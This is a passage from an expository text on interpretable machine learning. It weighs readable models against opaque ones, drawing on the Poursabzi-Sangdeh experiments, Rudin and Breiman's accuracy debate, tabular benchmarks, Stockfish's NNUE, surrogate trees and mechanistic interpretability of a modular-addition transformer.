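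Science, however, needs explanations as well as predictions. King observes that people usually choose a predictive model's problem, data representation and measure of success, and that the model need not offer any hypothesis to explain its predictions. He wants ultra-strong learning to be a central objective for AI scientists, meaning systems that form hypotheses and test them by experiment. The test would be whether scientists taught by such a system can do something they could not do before. This is closer to Michie's original interest than the teaching trials were.

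BACON, an early discovery program that King describes, shows what scientists gain from a symbolic result. It looked for ratios and products of measured quantities that stayed constant. Suppose a gas has volumes of 12, 6 and 3 litres at pressures of 1, 2 and 4 atmospheres. The product is 12 each time, so the program can state the law that pressure times volume is constant. A physicist can apply this law to a pressure of 3 atmospheres, ask why it holds, or look for conditions in which it fails. A neural network trained on many such measurements might predict the volume just as well, but the physicist would still have to find the law.

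*Explainable AI* (2026) therefore argues that scientists may accept a model that describes their data less accurately if it reveals a general mechanism. One method it recommends is symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit the data, continuing the work BACON began.

Some phenomena may have no short explanation. If the shape of a protein depends on thousands of small interactions, requiring scientists to use only models they can read would deprive them of good predictions and might not lead them to a theory. Scientists can also use an opaque model for its predictions while they look for a theory. The argument from shared knowledge is therefore a reason to pursue inspectable models, but not a reason to forbid opaque ones.

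Readable language can also hide gaps. King quotes an instruction from a laboratory protocol to incubate yeast "with shaking overnight". "Overnight" could mean anything from 12 to 24 hours, and "with shaking" could mean 20 or 400 revolutions per minute. He recommends that scientists publish each protocol in two versions, one in ordinary language that people can understand and criticise, and one in a formal language that machines can check and execute. It would be sensible to publish learned rules in both forms too, because a plain English translation may lose a condition in the formal rule.

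### Decisions that people can contest

A person who is refused a loan cannot argue with the decision without knowing what it was based on. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act does not require the model to be inspectable, so a provider may try to comply by giving a separate explanation of an opaque model. If that explanation leaves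 out the factor that decided the case, the applicant will contest the wrong reason.

### Testing instead of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often work without the understanding that critics demand of machine learning. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should choose a model that has proved reliable in careful tests over a readable one with weaker evidence.

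In the pneumonia case, the neural network was accurate on unseen patients, but those patients had already received the care it was supposed to help allocate, so the test did not expose its error. Running the network alongside doctors without showing them its predictions would not have exposed it either, since asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care. Only a trial in which its predictions affected admissions could have revealed the error, and such a trial might have harmed patients before anyone noticed the problem. Caruana and colleagues add that withholding or randomising care just to collect better data is usually unethical.

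London's comparison with drugs rests on stronger tests than these, because new drugs go through staged trials in which doctors watch for harm. A hospital could test a model in a similar way, with doctors free to overrule it. If the model passes under the conditions in which the hospital will use it, there is much less reason to also require that people can read it. Reading the model first would still help the hospital decide whether the trial is safe to begin and judge whether its results will hold when treatments or patients change.

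Hospitals and courts rely on human experts even though, by Michie's own account, experts are poor at stating the rules by which they decide. This is another difficulty for requiring that a learned model be inspectable. Michie and Johnston partly answer it by remarking that it is not too difficult to tell whether a policeman directing traffic is drunk or mad. People have long experience of how other people fail and can question them in terms that both sides understand, but they have much less experience of how a learned model fails. This difference justifies more caution with machines, though it would shrink if a model had a long record of use and its typical failures were well known.

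### When people can see how a model works

If inspection gives people control, those who can see how a model works should be better at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

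The researchers gave four groups different versions of a model. Two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other two used eight features. In one version of each kind, participants could see the amount by which the model multiplied each feature; in the other, they saw only its predictions. All the versions gave the same rounded predictions for the typical flats, so any difference in people's estimates for those flats came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model.

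After practising on ten flats, participants in the first experiment judged twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats were chosen so that the model would misprice them. It added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of how many a flat of that size would normally have. The more extreme of the two had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model valued it at 700,000 dollars more than the same flat with one bathroom.

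Participants who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), so in that sense they understood it. But on typical flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model (p = 0.5). On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see how either model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. The later experiments varied the conditions:

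| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the workings correct the three-bathroom error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first priced every flat without the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Yes (p < 0.001) |
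| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual flat | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The evidence is mixed for the less extreme trap, a one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's workings made larger errors when estimating the price, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

The third experiment used a standard measure of how far people move towards advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of one million and settles on 900,000 scores 0.5. The score did not differ significantly between people who saw the workings of the two-feature model and people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature one (p = 0.205).

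Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat itself. People who had already priced the flat for themselves, or who had read a warning, were more likely to notice its odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model may also have been influenced by their own accurate guess of its inflated prediction. The fourth experiment removed that guess and the effect remained, so the guess cannot fully explain it. People may also have trusted the model too much. In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were more confident in their model's predictions than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not repeat this result.

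The warning made people better at correcting the error whether or not they could see the model's workings. A company trying to improve oversight might therefore gain more from a program that detects unusual cases than from a readable model. But it would have to build that program, since the researchers in the experiment already knew which flats were unusual and wrote the warning themselves. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and showing its workings only on request.

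These experiments weaken the claim that readable models automatically improve supervision. They provide less evidence on whether a model should be inspectable at all, because the "black box" was a simple linear regression with its numbers hidden. The participants were also members of the public who judged one flat after another, whereas the pneumonia researchers could take their time studying a rule and ask doctors about it. Readability also helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the flats that the model would misprice. They did this by looking at the amount it added for each bathroom, and they acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box.

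## How much accuracy does an inspectable model give up?

Michie and Johnston wanted designers to sacrifice some performance for readability. How much they would have to sacrifice depends on the task and on which kinds of readable model they consider. Discussions of this cost often run together three different claims:

- No inspectable model can match the best opaque one on the task.
- An accurate inspectable model exists, but it is hard to find.
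- People can find an accurate inspectable model at an acceptable cost.

If a decision tree does badly in a test, this shows only that one method failed to find an accurate tree. There may be a better tree, or an accurate model of another readable kind, but finding it may take a long time. Shapiro's trees for the king-and-pawn endgame classified every position correctly, so making them readable did not reduce their accuracy, but building them took about six weeks.

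### How the vocabulary changes the cost

Suppose a clinic should refer a patient to a specialist if at least 10 of 20 symptoms are present. The length of this rule depends on the form in which a learner has to state it:

| Form | Length |
|---|---|
| Plain "if A and B and C ..." rules | 184,756 rules |
| Decision tree | 352,716 endpoints |
| Weighted sum | 21 numbers |
| A language that can count | One short sentence |

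A plain rule for referring a patient with exactly ten symptoms must mention all ten, because if it left one out, it would also cover a patient with only the other nine, who should not be referred. Each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten symptoms out of twenty therefore needs its own rule. A decision tree needs as many endpoints for "refer" and, by the same reasoning, another 167,960 for "do not refer", one for each way of choosing eleven absent symptoms. The weighted sum needs only a weight of 1 for each symptom and a threshold of 10.

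If the tree has to be small, it will be less accurate. Suppose that each symptom is present in half of all patients, independently of the others. Referring everyone would be right for 59 per cent of patients. The best tree that checks six symptoms in each patient would be right for 70 per cent, and the weighted sum would be right for all of them. A researcher who tried only small trees would conclude that making a model readable reduces accuracy by 30 percentage points, while one who also tried weighted sums would conclude that it does not reduce accuracy at all.

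Other rules suit trees better. Suppose the clinic should refer patients who have exactly one of two symptoms. A tree can express this rule with three questions, but a weighted sum cannot. Patients with neither symptom score zero and should not be referred, so the threshold must be above zero. Each symptom's weight would have to reach that threshold on its own, so the two weights together would exceed it, and the clinic would wrongly refer patients who have both symptoms.

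Learned weights are also less tidy than the ones in the example. With a threshold of 9.5, any twenty weights between 0.96 and 1.04 give the same answers as the sentence about ten symptoms. Someone who reads those 21 numbers has to notice that the variation in the weights doesn't affect the result.

### Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity

The best-known statement that readability reduces accuracy comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped create CART, a 1984 program that builds decision trees much as ID3 does. He also invented the random forest, which grows many trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Breiman (2001) listed the "conflict between simplicity and accuracy", which he called Occam, as one of three lessons from the preceding years of machine learning.

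He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction although nobody could interpret them. Morris (2020) gives some of the evidence in *Statistical Modeling The Two Cultures*. Random forests came first in a comparison of 18 methods over four datasets. On a fifth dataset, images of handwritten numerals, a neural network had an error rate of 5.1 per cent and the forest 6.2 per cent.

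In those tests, forests predicted better than the trees CART could find. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman treated this result as a fact about decision trees in general. Like ID3, CART never optimises the tree as a whole, so it can miss a tree that is both accurate and readable.

The clinic that refers patients with exactly one of two symptoms shows how this can happen. If all four combinations of the symptoms are equally common, asking about either symptom leaves both groups evenly split between "refer" and "do not refer", so the information gain is zero. An irrelevant attribute, such as the day of the week, will often match the answers slightly by chance, and a program that chooses by gain will then ask about that first. A search over whole trees would find the correct tree, which has three questions. Such a search was impractical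 on the computers of 1984, but Rudin reports that current methods find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

Rudin also thinks Breiman considered too few kinds of readable model. In a linear model, the predicted risk that a released prisoner will offend again must change by the same amount with every year of age. An additive model can let the risk fall with age and then level off, and a reader can still see the effect of age on a graph.

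Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had raised a similar objection in a 2001 commentary on Breiman. He found that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm.

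### Predicting re-arrest with three rules

In an earlier paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, after an analyst has prepared them well.

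Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS produced an equally accurate list of three if-then rules based on age and past crimes. A person to whom no rule applies gets a default prediction. A judge can work out the result without a computer.

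The three rules match COMPAS, but another model could be more accurate than both, since COMPAS may be a poor one. However, Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable methods predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine-learning methods, for several definitions of re-arrest and types of crime. This suggests that the available data do not allow much better predictions.

The short list may even be more accurate in practice, because it uses only a few facts and so gives staff fewer chances to make a mistake. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms. If each of 130 entries had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one error.

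Readability can also improve a model's accuracy during development. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, including cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Because the researchers could read their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. In the end, the most accurate models were small and used meaningful features.

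*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's policy, based on this view, that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The survey predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in these decisions. One reason is that failing to find a comparably accurate interpretable model proves very little, because an analyst may be able to rule out every tree of a certain size but not every readable model in every vocabulary.

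### Rashomon sets

Breiman used the name "Rashomon", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, for his observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin and her collaborators turned this into an argument against his conflict between accuracy and simplicity. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of a model f on the data, f* the best model in the class and θ a small margin. The Rashomon set is

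{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If a class contains 1,000 trees and 40 of them are within one percentage point of the best, the ratio for that margin is 0.04.

Rudin's argument starts from noise, meaning that cases with the same features can have different outcomes:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
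2. Complex models then do worse on new cases, because they have fitted accidents of the training data.
3. The analyst responds by choosing from a simpler class of models.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is good.
5. Simple models can closely imitate complex ones. If the set of good complex models is large enough, some simple models lie inside it.

Noise also produces many good models by shrinking the differences in accuracy between them. Without noise, a model that disagrees with a perfect one on 5 per cent of cases loses 5 points of accuracy. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of outcomes go against the underlying pattern at random, so the best possible accuracy is 70 per cent. Where the two models disagree, the worse one is still right 30 per cent of the time, so it loses only 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 2 points. More models therefore fall within any given margin of the best.

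The experiments support parts of the argument. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed Rashomon ratios for 19 datasets and found that they fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that when the Rashomon set was large, most learning methods performed similarly and small, accurate models existed. It recommends running several standard methods before searching for a readable model, which is harder. If the methods score about the same, the search is more likely to succeed.

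The popular version of the argument, that some of the many good models are probably readable, is too strong. In the clinic with twenty symptoms, infinitely many sets of weights give perfect answers, yet no tree with six questions per patient exceeds 70 per cent. Noise would narrow the gap but not close it. If 30 per cent of the recorded answers were wrong at random, the weighted sum would score 70 per cent and the best such tree 58. Rudin herself states the necessary condition that the simple class must be able to represent the complex one sufficiently well. Whether it can depends on the vocabulary, and counting Rashomon sets among complex models does not settle the question.

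### Comparisons on tables of data

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. Older results favoured simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of datasets. The gap may still matter. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model gets 90 per cent right where guessing gets 50, the simple model might get 86, making 14 errors per hundred cases instead of 10.

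*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable models with one another, testing nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven for classification on 79. It limited trees to six levels because deeper ones would have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

Symbolic regression and the explainable boosting machine, a version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data, were best at predicting numbers. Ordinary linear models were worst. In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but most methods' results overlapped, without a stable ranking. Comparing an opaque model with a linear one can therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model, at least when the task is to predict a number.

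Billa and colleagues also describe an "interpretability tax", by which they mean that methods that explicitly aim for small models took much longer to train. The extra time is spent searching for a model, so it does not indicate whether an accurate one exists. An organisation that trains a model only once may readily accept the longer training. The study included no opaque models, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

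*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a readable model, an explainable boosting machine, with nine others. In one setting, the readable model scored 0.8430 on data from a health survey. XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many trees by boosting, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and TabICL, a large neural network for tables, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, the readable model was not inferior to any of the others in any setting.

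The opaque models also took more computation to run. The explainable boosting machine made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The models had nearly the same scores but made different predictions. The explainable boosting machine's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees but only 0.83 with those of the neural networks. This fits Breiman's observation that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data.

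One health survey cannot represent all tables, and larger comparisons are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053, with the Elo system from chess. A difference of d points means that the stronger method should win on a share of datasets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91 per cent of the time. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 ranking of 99 methods. Linear models scored 988 and LightGBM, another system of boosted trees, scored 1,411. TabFM scored 1,781. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that has trained on many other tables and uses the rows of a new one as examples to make predictions. These scores imply that LightGBM should beat a linear model on about 92 per cent of datasets, and that TabFM should do so on about 99 per cent.

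These are large differences in rank, but Elo ignores the size of each win, so a method that was a tenth of a point more accurate than its rival on every dataset would look overwhelmingly better. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. An increase from 84 to 86 per cent removes one error in eight. A bank might value that highly, while a doctor might prefer to keep a model whose mistakes she can recognise.

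TabFM's lead also depends on the datasets used. It was 370 points ahead of LightGBM on the 51 datasets, but only 124 ahead on a broader suite of 142 in *TabAbax*. This lowers its expected share of wins against LightGBM from 89 to 67 per cent.

Some of the opaque models' accuracy comes from combining models. In *TabArena*, the three highest-ranked methods would all have fallen behind CatBoost without ensembling, which averages versions of a method with different settings. A combination of all the methods did better still. Every model added to an average gives a reader more to check, which helps explain why readability and accuracy conflict at the top of such rankings.

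Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they couldn't. The newer rankings make that claim hard to defend for tables in general, though the heart survey fits it. But *TabArena* tests every method on a fixed version of the data and does not let analysts improve the features, so it leaves out the benefit Rudin found in New York, where reading the models led to better data.

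### Images and language

Opaque networks have a much clearer lead on images. Rudin accepts this and attributes it to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. When the input determines the right answer, extra complexity can keep improving accuracy, and fewer models perform equally well, so a simple one is less likely to be among them.

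The lack of a suitable vocabulary matters at least as much. Each of Breiman's handwritten numerals was a 16 by 16 grid of grey squares. A rule such as "if square 37 is dark and square 52 is light, the numeral is a 7" is explicit, but it fails if the writer starts slightly further to the right. A useful rule would refer to strokes and corners, which are not among the 256 inputs. Somebody has to define them, or a network has to learn something equivalent in its weights.

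Language is a difficult case for the explanation from noise. Rudin counts it among the problems with little noise, which is reasonable for a task such as recognising which language a sentence is in. But language models learn largely by predicting the next word, which is often very uncertain. After "she ordered a", the next word might be "coffee", "taxi" or "book". Yet large networks predict the next word far better than any model that people can read. A complex model can therefore be more accurate even on a noisy problem, if there is also a great deal of structure to learn.

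In her 2018 paper, Rudin argued that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. For complex subjects, she suggested case-based reasoning, in which a model justifies its answer by comparison with known examples. A reader can check whether the comparison is sensible, but may be unable to see how the network measured the similarity between two images.

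### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Chess offers an unusually clean measurement, because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, replaced a readable component and left the rest in place. Stockfish searches through possible lines of play and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated this value from chess concepts that experts had written into the program and then tuned over many test games. In August 2020 the developers added NNUE, a small neural network trained on evaluations of millions of positions, which calculates the value from basic inputs instead. After a typical move, the program needs to recalculate only part of the network, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

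Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the versions. In 60,000 games on one processor thread, the neural version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. With draws counted as half a point, it scored 63 per cent, equivalent to a lead of 92.8 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on eight threads, the lead was 89.5 points. The margin of error was about 2 points in each match.

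The neural version of Stockfish won although, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, it examined about half as many positions per second. Better evaluation of each position more than made up for the slower search. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports a larger gain for the next official release, but that version also differed from its predecessor in other ways.

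The gap continued to grow. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that reproduces the program's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind the neural one and dates its removal to August 2023. With a gap that large, the neural version would be expected to score about 81 per cent against it. The developers had kept both evaluations for three years, but eventually had little reason to maintain the weaker one.

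This is strong evidence that chess experts could not write down everything the network had learned. It is weaker evidence that no readable evaluation could match the network, because people, not a symbolic learner, wrote the old one. A program that searched for its own concepts, as MIGO did in noughts and crosses, might get closer, though nobody has shown that it would.

How much the loss matters depends on the user. Someone preparing for a match between computers needs all the playing strength available, but a player who wants to know why a position is bad might learn more from the old evaluation, which was already far stronger than any human and divided its score into named parts.

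### Learning from fewer games

Readable models can have the advantage when data is scarce. In experiments by Muggleton and Hocquette, MIGO learned to play well in fewer games than MENACE, Q-learning and deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move. The noughts-and-crosses games started from 12 positions, seven winnable and five drawn. The researchers averaged results over 20 runs for noughts and crosses and 40 runs for Hexapawn on a three-by-three board.

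MIGO needs fewer games because each of its rules covers many positions, whereas MENACE and ordinary Q-learning cannot apply what they learn in one position to another. Deep Q-learning can generalise, but in these experiments it did so only after many games.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the neural network. Muggleton and Hocquette used settings that suited noughts and crosses and did not tune them for Hexapawn, where deep Q-learning did worst. MIGO could also get the idea of three in a line from its built-in definition of a won position, while the other learners had to discover everything through wins and losses.

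MIGO needed fewer games but not always less computing time. In noughts and crosses it was faster than deep Q-learning, which took 0.24 seconds per game. On a four-by-four Hexapawn board, MIGO took nearly 4 seconds, against about 0.2 for deep Q-learning. The rules are slow to use on larger boards because checking whether a move wins requires a search through the replies. Fewer trials might justify the extra calculation for a robot that wears down with every trial, but probably not for a computer that can play millions of simulated games.

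Neural networks can also learn from small amounts of data if they have first trained on related problems. On the 33 *TabArena* datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, the foundation model TabPFNv2 beat the other methods by a large margin. Two of the benchmark's authors had helped to develop TabPFNv2, but later foundation models from other groups have also done well on it. MIGO and TabPFNv2 both benefit from prior knowledge. A person can read the definitions and templates that MIGO started with, whereas TabPFNv2's prior knowledge is stored in its weights.

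## Can rules be recovered from a trained neural network?

Someone with an accurate neural network may want to keep it and extract readable rules from it. If this worked, a weak learner could become a strong one without losing accuracy. Researchers have trained readable models to imitate a network's answers, and have worked out the calculation its weights perform. In one study of chess, researchers extracted individual concepts from a network and taught them to people through examples.

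### The duality principle

In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* (1996), Muggleton and Michie wanted programs to be both fast and readable. They proposed that software which deals with people should have two connected levels: a procedural level that calculates quickly and accurately, and a declarative level that states in logic what the program is for, what its goals are and what it assumes about its users. Software engineers already wrote specifications in logic, but had little use for them once the program was correct. Muggleton and Michie wanted people to be able to query the declarative level while the program was running.

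One example is an electronic diary. A user has a meeting every Thursday at four o'clock for eight weeks, except on public holidays and her child's birthday. She enters a few examples and counter-examples with the mouse. An inductive logic programming system proposes a general rule, and the diary translates it into English for her to approve. Ordinary procedural code still draws the calendar and does the date arithmetic.

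Muggleton and Michie accepted opaque learning where nobody needs to understand the result, and thought one should then use whichever reasonably efficient algorithm predicts best. For other cases they set a demanding standard, by which an interaction is intelligible if the machine's descriptions of the concepts used in it remain logically equivalent to some of the user's own concepts. The diary's "public holiday" must therefore cover exactly the days that the user means by it.

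In the diary, the readable level controls the fast one, so correcting a rule changes what the program does. Rules recovered from a trained network usually only describe it. The pneumonia researchers could delete the asthma rule from their rule-based model, but deleting the same rule from a description of the neural network would not have changed the network's weights.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

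A surrogate is a readable model that learns to reproduce another model's answers. One of the best-known early methods is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s. It builds a decision tree as follows:

1. It gives the training cases to the network and records the network's answers, which replace the correct ones.
2. It looks for the question that best separates the cases by those answers, much as ID3 does. A question may take the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?"
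3. If too few cases reach some point in the tree, it generates artificial cases that fit the answers so far and asks the network to classify them.
4. It expands the branch where more detail is likely to improve agreement most, and stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

An ordinary tree learner has fewer cases to work with after every split. The third step removes this difficulty, because the network can classify as many cases as TREPAN generates. The second step gives the tree more expressive tests, so the clinic's rule about ten of twenty symptoms, which took 352,716 endpoints in a plain tree, can be written as a single test.

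TREPAN does not use the network's weights, so it can imitate any classifier. For the same reason, it can show which answers the network gives but not how the network computes them.

The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it describes. High fidelity does not fix the surrogate's accuracy. Suppose that a network sorts e-mails into spam and legitimate messages and is right about 92 per cent of them, and that a surrogate agrees with it on 95 per cent. The two disagree on 5 per cent, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right each time. Let *x* be the percentage of all e-mails on which they disagree and the network is right. The surrogate loses *x* points of accuracy there and gains 5 − *x* points on the other disagreements, so its accuracy is

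92 − x + (5 − x) = 97 − 2x.

The surrogate's accuracy can range from 87 per cent, if the network is right every time the two disagree, to 97 per cent, if the surrogate is. A surrogate that scores 97 would be the better spam filter, but it would misdescribe the network just as often as one that scores 87.

The average also doesn't show which cases the surrogate and the network disagree on. If one pneumonia patient in twenty has asthma, a surrogate could have 95 per cent fidelity and still disagree with the network about every asthmatic. A doctor who read the surrogate would see nothing wrong with how it handles asthma, and might approve a network that sends those patients home.

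### Does an imperfect explanation misdescribe the model?

Rudin's 2018 paper makes this a general objection. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. One that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a person who depends on it cannot tell which cases are wrong. She also objects that a surrogate may use different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age. A linear model might therefore attribute an effect of age to race.

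The first part of the objection is too strong if it rules out every approximation. A map leaves out most of the ground it covers, but walkers still use it safely when they know what it omits. A surrogate could likewise give a useful overview if its publisher reported fidelity separately for each group of cases and marked the regions where it fails. A perfect surrogate would also be useful, because it would give the same answers as the network in a readable form. The owner should then use the surrogate and retire the network.

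The objection is much stronger for a single decision. Someone refused a loan needs the reason that applied to her, even if the surrogate's explanation is right for most other applicants. A surrogate can also match the network on every past case and still give the wrong reason. If everyone in the data with a high income has a mortgage, and no one else does, a surrogate that tests income will match a network that responds only to mortgages. The two would differ on an applicant with a high income and no mortgage. Neither surrogate is logically equivalent to its network, so neither makes its network intelligible by Muggleton and Michie's standard.

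### Reading the mechanism of a small network

A more ambitious approach, called mechanistic interpretability, looks inside the network to work out what its parts calculate. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported one of its most complete early results in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network on which language models are based, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

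The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it learned only those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it had learned to do the sum with trigonometry:

1. It converts each number *a* into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. The whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
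2. It combines the values for *a* and *b* by identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which has its highest value, 1, when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the results for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the answer with the highest total wins.

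In the example, 150 − 37 is 113, so all five angles are whole turns and, if the frequencies count equally, the answer 37 scores 5. With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as much as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, 45 scores 0.998 and 37 scores 1. Over all five frequencies, 45 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with that sum reduced the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. Simple formulas, each with a single frequency, described 433 of the 512 units in the network's largest layer well. Replacing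 those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.

These tests are more demanding than measuring fidelity because they check the steps as well as the answers. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after division by 113" has almost perfect fidelity to the trained network and is far easier to read than an account of the sines and cosines the network uses. But the rule is not faithful to the mechanism, because a faithful account must give the reason that produced the behaviour. The short rule is what a child learning this arithmetic needs, but an engineer who wants to predict what will happen if some of the units fail needs the account with sines and cosines.

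Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the work took a great deal of manual effort on one small task. They knew the correct rule before they started, and mathematicians had already named the functions they found in the weights. Both advantages are rare in practice.

### More than one description of the same network

Two networks can learn the same task in different ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, review work by Zhong and colleagues, who found two mechanisms for modular addition. The "clock" adds the two numbers' angles on a circle, as in the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The "pizza" averages the numbers' two points on the circle. Which one appears depends on the training settings, and some networks contain both.

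McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a more general procedure, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, for example, the third must be 10. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that each unit instead responds to a group of numbers that are close together when reordered according to the unit's frequency, and that the correct answer lies where several such groups overlap. They also show that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number one divides by.

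The clock and the general procedure can both be correct, because they describe the same weights at different levels of detail. Recovering a rule therefore means choosing how much detail to leave out, and a general rule can be wrong for the next network. An earlier team proposed one algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations (reorderings of a list). Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

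### Describing how the network changed

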